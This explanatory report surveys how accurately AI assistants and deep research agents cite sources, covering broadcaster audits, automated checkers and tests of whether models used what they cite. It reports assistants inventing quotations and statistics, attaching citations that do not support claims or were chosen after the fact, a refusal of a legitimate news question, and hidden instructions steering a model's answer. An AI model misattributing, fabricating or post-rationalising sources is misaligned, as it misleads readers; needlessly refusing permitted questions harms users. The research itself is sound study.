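According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), the journalists found significant problems in 51% of all answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Thirteen percent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had altered wording or did not appear in the article.

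Press Gazette quotes Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, as saying that the assistants do not distinguish current from archive material. In the BBC's next study, for example, Copilot was asked whether people should worry about bird flu. It said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

### The same questions in 14 languages

The BBC then repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) reports tests by 22 news organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the organisations asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions. Some also asked their own questions about local or national news.

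In all, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the extra ones, without knowing which assistant had written each answer. They rated a problem as significant if it had a material effect, for example if an error could seriously mislead a reader.

This table shows what share of answers to the shared questions had significant problems. The accuracy column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out errors in direct quotations, which journalists rated separately.

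| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Accuracy | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini produced more than half of the answers with significant sourcing problems. Without Gemini, the share of answers with such problems falls from 31% to 18%. Yet Gemini had the lowest share of answers with significant factual errors, so many of its answers may have been accurate but given readers no good way to check them.

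The sourcing rating covers failures such as citing a page that does not support the answer, citing no page, or crediting an organisation without linking to its work. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a sourcing claim that was incorrect or that the journalists could not verify; no other assistant did so in more than 4%. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited "CBC News", but none of the five sources it listed was from CBC.

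The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's sourcing failures. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the BBC/EBU report suggests that Gemini may have followed it by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. Most people don't begin a question this way, so Gemini's 72% may overstate how often its sourcing fails in everyday use.

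These figures also can't be compared directly with citation recall and precision, which count individual sentences and citations. The journalists gave each answer one sourcing rating, and a long answer has more chances to contain an error. If every answer made ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious sourcing error, about 40% of answers would contain at least one.

### Errors that a link did not prevent

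Some wrong answers cited pages that contained the right numbers. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The cited article mentions 219 events, but researchers had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. That is 86% of the events studied, while ChatGPT's answer implies 11%. A reader who searched the page for 25 or 219 would have found either number, much as a reader could find Bing's 37.4% in Gap's results.

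Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity gave three inaccurate quotations when asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. It had reworded one from a BBC article and seemed to have invented the other two. WebGPT's check on quotations would have rejected all three.

Long lists of sources could give a false impression of research. When VRT asked about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but do not support it.

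A chatbot can also treat a source's lack of coverage as evidence for a claim. Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Although the broadcaster had said nothing either way, Perplexity concluded that, according to GPB, he had not given one.

This study also found second-hand sourcing. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, 58% were Wikipedia pages. The BBC/EBU report suggests that a lawsuit may explain this, since CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but it does not establish whether the case affected ChatGPT's choice of sources. CBC also pointed out that Wikipedia often relies on news reporting, so a Wikipedia link may lead readers to a summary of an article they could have read directly.

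Journalists, who were paid to check the answers and often already knew the story, said that checking a single answer could take several hours.

### How the design affects the rates

Journalists who know a story can notice errors that most readers would miss. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience, when RTVE's article suggested he lacked preparation. But journalists may judge their own organisation's material more strictly than an outsider would. Public broadcasters have to be impartial, so they were particularly careful about wording that might make them appear to hold an opinion. When Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, SVT called the answer "deeply troubling".

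The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. The EBU (2025) says that it and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the report includes many examples with the journalists' reasons. Project teams also checked every significant problem for evidence, which would have removed some unjustified complaints, but the report describes no similar check on answers that journalists had passed.

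The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one organisation to 67% at another, although all of them used the same 30 questions. Part of the difference may come from how strictly each group of journalists applied the ratings. Language may also matter, since answers in English were much less likely to have no links. Each organisation reviewed only about 30 answers per assistant, and the report warns against using the results to rank countries or languages.

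The choice of questions made an even larger difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers started with questions that audiences had searched for and chose those that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not try to trick the assistants. The error rate would probably have been higher with more questions about breaking news and lower with more about simple facts.

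The test also gave the assistants better access than usual. Many of the broadcasters block AI crawlers, but they lifted the blocks only while collecting answers. In everyday use, an assistant may have to rely on copies or other sites for the same story.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The report cites OpenAI research suggesting that models are rewarded in training and testing for guessing when they are unsure. But declining isn't always the better response. Copilot refused to tell the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about the Frosta case, a major news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients, even though NRK had published plenty of reliable reporting on it.

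The BBC/EBU report does not include replies from the companies.

### Signs of improvement

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give some idea of whether the assistants improved. Its journalists evaluated 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025.

| Answers with significant problems | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
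| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall from 51% to 37% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems could be. Sourcing improved for three of the assistants. Copilot's share of answers with significant sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The number of answers with no link to a specific page fell from 25 in the first round to one in the second.

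The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the free versions were worse, the real improvement was larger than the table shows. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for the assistants. That would make the improvement look larger than it was.

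There is less evidence from 2026. In January, the readership research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a Polish replication. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes its results as similar to those from other languages and countries. This suggests that the problems extend to Polish, but without an earlier Polish round for comparison, the replication can't show whether the assistants had improved.

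The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the October figures at a United Nations event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures came from answers collected more than a year before the event. OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, with a version of GPT-5 before the broadcasters published their report.

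## Automated checks, from benchmarks to research reports

The journalists in the broadcasters' study sometimes needed several hours to check one answer. To check thousands of answers, researchers use a program that works in three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and work out which citations belong to each.
2. Fetch the cited pages.
3. Give a language model each claim and the text of its sources, and ask whether the text supports the claim.

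Researchers call the model in the third step the judge, but errors can enter at any step.

### A standard for the judge to apply

Automating the third step required a precise definition of support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one, "attributable to identified sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement meets this standard if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this passage, [statement]". The Stanford annotators later applied much the same test to Bing Chat and Perplexity.

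The statement must first make sense by itself. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a chatbot might answer "he was 25 years old". A checker has to fill in who "he" was and which album the user meant. If the cited paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age, Rashkin and colleagues still count the claim as supported, because a reader can work out the age from the dates.

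They give a harder example, in which a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To accept from this that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, a reader must add the numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. People may reasonably disagree about how much of this a source can leave to the reader and still support the claim.

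### ALCE and the first automatic scores

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automatically measures citation recall and precision. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including ELI5. The system under test retrieves 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages for each sentence. ALCE evaluates the citations with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

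To measure recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses TRUE to check whether together they entail it. To measure precision, it also tests each citation separately. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence on its own and the remaining passages still do.

The earlier sentence about Marrowby Bridge cites one page for its steel and another for its lanes, and both citations would still count. If it also cited a third page that covers both facts, the first two citations would become irrelevant under this rule. A person would probably say they partly support the sentence, but TRUE can output only yes or no. Gao and colleagues say this is why ALCE's precision scores are lower than those of human annotators.

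To test the automatic scores, they had people judge some of the same systems. This table shows recall on ELI5 and on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Questions | System | Human recall | ALCE recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ChatGPT | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| ASQA | ChatGPT, best of four answers | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| ASQA | Vicuna-13B | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT, best of four answers | 59.7% | 63.0% |
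| ELI5 | Vicuna-13B | 13.4% | 13.6% |

TRUE matched the human verdict on only 85.1% of individual recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Most of the averages are still very close because its errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

Automatic and human scores differed more when ChatGPT wrote four answers and the program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points when measured by ALCE but by only 4.6 when judged by people. As with WebGPT's reward model, choosing answers by a judge's score favours those the judge overrates, so a developer should measure the improvement with another judge or with people.

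Gao and colleagues also tested adding citations after the answer is written, which Metzler and colleagues had warned about. On ELI5, ChatGPT's recall was 51.1% when it had five passages to read, but 15.5% when it answered from memory and the program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. The answers from memory covered more of the points in the reference answers and were often correct, but they did not resemble any passage the program could find.

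Many later checkers use a general-purpose language model as the judge, and some split sentences into smaller claims, as the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes.

### Medical answers with and without search

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a checker that uses a language model at almost every stage. A model writes a question from a piece of medical text. The system under test answers in two or three sentences and gives a web address for every medical fact. A model then splits the answer into separate facts and judges whether the sources contain each one. The prompts appear in an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024).

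According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* tested five models on 1,200 questions and checked over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The paper's automated verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed doctors 88% of the time.

Models without web access had to produce URLs from memory, and only 40% to 70% of those URLs were valid. A version of GPT-4 with search did not invent URLs, but nearly half of its answers still contained at least one statement that its sources did not support.

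The 2025 paper reports a similar result for GPT-4o with web search. About 30% of the model's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. Across all the models, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported.

### Links that work and claims that fail

Deep research systems also often cite real pages that do not support the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 language models with 130 research questions in *Cited but Not Verified*. They ran the models in a research agent with web search, so the results do not describe the model developers' own deep research products. Their program extracted the citations from each report and checked whether each link opened. A model judged whether the page was about the same subject as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

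This table shows seven of the models. The first column gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
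| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a real page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues suggest a reason in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026). Search systems that compare vectors match pages to a claim by subject, so a search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom can return a study that found the treatment did not work.

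In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, a claim passes the first two checks but fails the third. A report stated that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cited the government's page on the case.

- **Link:** the address leads to a real page, so the citation passes.
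- **Subject:** the page is about this investigation, so the citation passes again.
- **Support:** the page's timetable gives the date of the decision and the closure as 3 November, so the claim fails.

The score depends on how the checker divides the sentence. The citation scores zero if the checker treats the sentence as one claim, but if it checks the commitments, the closure and the date separately, the page supports two of the three claims.

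The same test also produced the opposite case, a correct claim with a bad citation. A report gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, which other sources confirmed, but cited a page that the researchers could not find, even in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They concluded that the page had never existed. The archive does not hold every page, so this is strong evidence but not proof. A link check would catch the bad citation, but the failed link would not mean that the price was wrong.

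### Why the rates vary so much

According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's deep research and 94% for Claude with search. Rasheed and colleagues cite a range of 40% to 80% from another audit, DeepTRACE. The frontier models that Onweller and colleagues tested ranged from 39% to 77%.

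Some of Onweller and colleagues' scoring rules may have lowered their figures. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about. It compares the claim with each cited page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages can fail against both. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it.

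The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with that number but would fit 30 questions per model. If so, Pixtral Large's figures would come from only five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. With a limit of two calls, pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which the paper describes as 42%.

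The researchers think the models had too much material to combine accurately. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The paper does not give how many citations each result is based on. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 calls, so 16.7% is probably not typical of long searches.

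### Which stage introduces the errors

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of three deep research systems whose code is public: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. These were the top three open systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, and the study used 20 of the benchmark's questions.

In these systems, several model-driven components, called agents, pass information to one another. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A fact or its citation can be lost at any step, so Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. They called a sentence a hallucination if the input did not support it. An agent could still make a citation error in a supported sentence by relying on a note without a source, dropping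 the citation, or citing only some of the sources needed.

| Result | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were in the citations. In one case, AI-Q's researcher noted what Berkshire Hathaway had told shareholders in 1992 and cited the letter, but the orchestrator kept the fact and dropped the link. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its internal notes, which readers cannot open. Some claims that failed the check may therefore have had good evidence that the system did not pass on to readers.

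TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. It runs on a much smaller model than the other two orchestrators, which may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this by changing the model. TrajectoryKit did about as well as MS-Agent on a separate measure of report quality, so that measure did little to reveal these errors.

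An early error can also survive several careful steps. When AI-Q searched for news about the US Space Force, the search tool's summary included a commitment to share tracking data, though none of the pages mentioned such a commitment. AI-Q's researcher agent repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator then repeated it with the same links.

Summaries of one page were the most reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples. AI-Q's summaries of several pages had mistakes in 62.0%. AI-Q's researcher had the highest rate in that system, 70.8%, but the tracing attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports to it, partly because many of its notes never reached a report. The tracing also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes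 the error only to the orchestrator.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors were about four points, so these gains could partly be chance. Precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the extracts. The quality scores hardly changed.

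### How far to trust the judge

A high agreement rate can make an automated judge look better than it is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a checker that decides whether cited works exist and that agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 citations. But 88% of those citations were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%.

Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

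κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the program that always answers "real" gets 0.

In two studies of specialist subjects, automated checks matched human judgments to different degrees. *GANDR* (2026) tests a system that checks legal claims and gives one of four verdicts. The system often agreed with two law-trained annotators that a claim lacked proper support, but disagreed with them about what was wrong. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses an automated judge to decide whether a quotation supports a clinical claim fully, partly or not at all. On 70 examples, the judge agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

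| Study | Question for the judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Do the cited passages support the sentence? | 85.1% | 0.70 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Which error, if any, did the agent make? | 76% | 0.62 |
| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts fits the legal claim? | 45.8% | 0.28 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | How well does the quotation support the claim? | 91.4% and 88.6% | 0.86 and 0.81 |

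The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but judges seem to do better with a short piece of evidence and a simple question. Hirsch and colleagues' figure is based on 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, so it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the other two systems.

A good result for one model as a judge does not carry over to another. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of humanitarian situation reports, four models each agreed with human labels at least 70% of the time, but only one reached a kappa of 0.7. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) gave two models the same instructions for judging biomedical answers, and one had very low agreement with both human annotators on the verdicts.

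The instructions can also blur the line between full and partial support. Hirsch and colleagues told their judge to give full marks if the sources supported "most information in the statement", and to call support partial if the sources covered more than half of the statement but left out or contradicted a small part. The sentence about Amazon's investigation, with its wrong date, could fit either description.

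Judges do not all err in the same direction. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge was slightly stricter than the annotators, while the model in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* was usually more lenient than the people who checked it. Random errors also make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. A system whose sources support 80% of its claims will score 76%, and one at 40% will score 48%. The better system still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 28.

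Comparisons can therefore be reliable even when the exact percentages are not. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write research briefs on a laptop. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources (the paper's measure of "faithfulness") rose from 45% to 58%. Making the judge more or less strict changed the percentages, but the improvement remained, and a second judge also found it.

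### Missing pages and missing claims

Even a perfect judge can only assess the text it receives. A paywall, a block on automated visitors or a slow connection may stop a program from opening a page that a subscriber or an ordinary visitor could read. The page may also have changed since the chatbot used it. Hirsch and colleagues avoided these problems by checking the copies each system saved while it worked, but outsiders seldom have such copies for commercial products.

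*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of cited addresses were fabricated, and points out that scores for support will be too high if the checker assumes every address is real. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which ten lead nowhere and 72 support their claims. The score is 72% if the checker counts all the citations, but 80% if it counts only the 90 pages it could open.

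The first step can also miss claims, and a sentence from which no claim is extracted cannot fail the check. The annotators for *GANDR* labelled the claims that its program had extracted, so they could not notice any that it had left out.

### Scores that rise when a system says less

A system can improve its score by making fewer claims or citing fewer sources. Pixtral Large scored higher on support than GPT-5.4 (51.4% against 47.7%), but it produced a cited report for only 17% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 produced one for every question.

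Chaganti measured this effect directly by testing three methods of repairing a draft. The methods raised the share of cited claims that had support by dropping weak claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. But the repaired drafts also cited fewer of the papers that a good answer should have used. When Chaganti multiplied the share of cited claims that had support by the share of these papers that were cited, none of the methods improved on the original drafts. The support score also ignored sentences without citations, which made up more than half of the sentences in the main experiment.

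Gao and colleagues had anticipated one form of this in ALCE. A system that copies the first passage it finds and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores. ALCE also measures fluency and correctness, so an answer that copies a whole passage loses marks for being unnaturally long, and one that copies only two sentences loses marks for omitting too much.

Another remedy is to check the sentences that have no citations. The ReportBench benchmark compares cited statements with their sources and searches the web for evidence about the rest, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research. The survey found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

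### An evidence link for every claim

Rasheed and colleagues argue that developers should make reports easier to check. They propose that a system link each important claim to the specific evidence for it and record whether that evidence supports or contradicts the claim. The system would check these links as it writes and store them in a form that people and programs can search afterwards.

They suggest measuring four things: how many claims have such links, whether the links are sound, whether the report shows conflicts between sources, and how much work it takes a reader to check the report. The last measure is unusual, since the benchmarks described above score the finished text without measuring the reader's time. Checking whether reports show conflicts could also discourage the selective quotation that OpenAI worried about with WebGPT.

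Links like these would show a checker which sentences a citation covers and where the evidence is on the page. In the Amazon example, the claim about February 2024 would be linked to the line in the timetable that gives 3 November, so a reader or a model could see that the dates differ. But a system can still link a claim to a source that does not support it. AI-Q's claim about the Space Force kept its links as it passed through two agents, yet the linked articles did not contain the claim.

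## Whether the model used the source it cites

If a model generates from its training the claim that Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931, and the system then finds a page that gives this year, the citation would pass both human audits and automated checks. These test whether the page supports the claim, not whether the model used the page to produce it.

If a program looks for sources only after the model has finished writing, the citations it adds don't show what the model relied on. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design. GopherCite is a less clear case because it writes its answer before the quotation but has the search results in its context while writing both. Menick and colleagues trained it to make the two agree, but did not try to guarantee that the quotation showed why the model had made the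 claim.

### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation shows where a claim came from, an irrelevant addition to another document should not move it while the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere had trained to write cited answers:

1. Give the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and note which passage it cites for a short phrase in its answer, such as "Emperor penguin".
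2. Add that phrase, without any context, to a different passage.
3. Ask again and see whether the model now cites the altered passage for the phrase.

| Where the researchers added the phrase | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of its new answers, and the 12% figure (116 of 936) excludes the answers that did not repeat it.

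Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common. Their test directly shows that the model's choice of citation can depend on matching words, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the passage it cited the first time.

The 57% figure is the highest of three results for one model from 2024, in a test where the researchers had planted words to attract the citation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) overstates it by giving it as the upper limit for post-rationalised citations in current systems.

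### A replication with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

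When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on questions from the same source that Wallat and colleagues had used. On three other datasets, the figures were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. The two studies used different models and chose the planted words differently, so the fall from 57% does not show that models have improved. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every answer, including those that did not repeat the planted words. Excluding those answers would probably raise the 14.0% only to between 19% and 23%.

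The researchers' main addition was to check how often the model would have cited the passage with nothing planted in it. This matters most for passages the model had already cited for something else. Counting any citation of the altered passage, the rate was 79% to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11% to 20%.

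Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably better than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on one dataset. This is not surprising, because the rewards never depended on whether the citation was right. However, the agents normally run their own searches, and in this test they had to work from five fixed passages.

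Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that all these results could have another explanation: the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following its instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

### Removing the cited page

A more obvious test is to take the cited page away. The effect of page d on claim c is then

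effect = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

Removing any page leaves the system with less information, so *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) also removes an equal amount of uncited material and compares the two losses. Answers also vary by chance. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a test of a search agent running on GPT-5.4, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed when the model wrote its answer again from the same material.

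Even a careful removal test can mislead when two pages say the same thing. Suppose a chatbot reads a local history page (A) and a newspaper article (B), both of which say that Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931. It answers 1931 and cites page A. These are invented probabilities that it gives the same answer with different pages in view:

| Pages the model can read | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
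| B only | 94% |
| A only | 94% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing page A lowers the probability by only one point, but that doesn't rule out A's influence on the answer. The model may have taken the year from A and switched to B when A was removed. Only the last row shows that it needed one of the pages.

If the probability had stayed at 94% with neither page, the model could evidently have answered from memory, but that would not prove it did so when it had the pages.

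### Estimating each passage's contribution

ContextCite deals with some of this by removing many random combinations of text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the text that the model read into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, so that each has an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would write the same statement from what is left.
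4. Repeat this, for instance 32 times, and fit a formula that predicts p from the sources present.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the source's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that a few sentences usually account for a statement. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

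In the bridge example, each page counts as one source. On the formula's logarithmic scale, the four probabilities in the table become 2.94, 2.75, 2.75 and −1.39. Adding page A raises the value by 0.19 when B is present and by 4.14 when it is not. If all four combinations occur equally often, A's weight is the average of these two increases, about 2.2 before any adjustment by the fitting method, and B's is the same. These scores correctly show that the pages mattered, which removing only one page failed to show, but they can't show which page the model used when it had both.

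Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions and news summaries. With only 32 rounds, it matched or beat the simpler methods they tried at finding the sentences whose removal made the statement less likely.

The method can also identify a sentence that the model misread. If a chatbot says that Marrowby Bridge opened in 1929, no sentence supports the claim, but the sentence about building work should get a high score. When the researchers hid instructions in the text to control the model's answer, those instructions received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

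### Changing a fact on the page

One way to test whether a model used a source is to change a fact in the source and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a year or other number that appeared in both the answer and the source passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original.

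| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

In one case the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of those passages. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to their other claims, so a reader could not identify the claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

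Small details of the test had a large effect on the results. At first the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they changed the titles too, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The size of the change also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years from the truth, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that normally relies on its sources may still rightly reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures this resistance.

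In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value, gave the one it had learned in training and pointed out that the source looked wrong, which is more useful than choosing one number. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages. Without these answers, the model's rate of answering from the passages would be 20.0%.

Abbas and colleagues also tried, without altering the passages, to identify which claims the model made from memory. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers believe this is because a model can fall back on other passages or its memory when text is removed, so removal has little effect whether the claim came from the passages or from memory.

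Asking the model the question without any passages doesn't show whether it used the source either, because a model that knows a fact may still rely on the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

An automated support checker also performed at chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checkers are bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. In their experiment, however, the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a better checker should have detected the mismatch. Their argument is stronger for unaltered pages, where the answer and the page agree.

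### Looking inside a model

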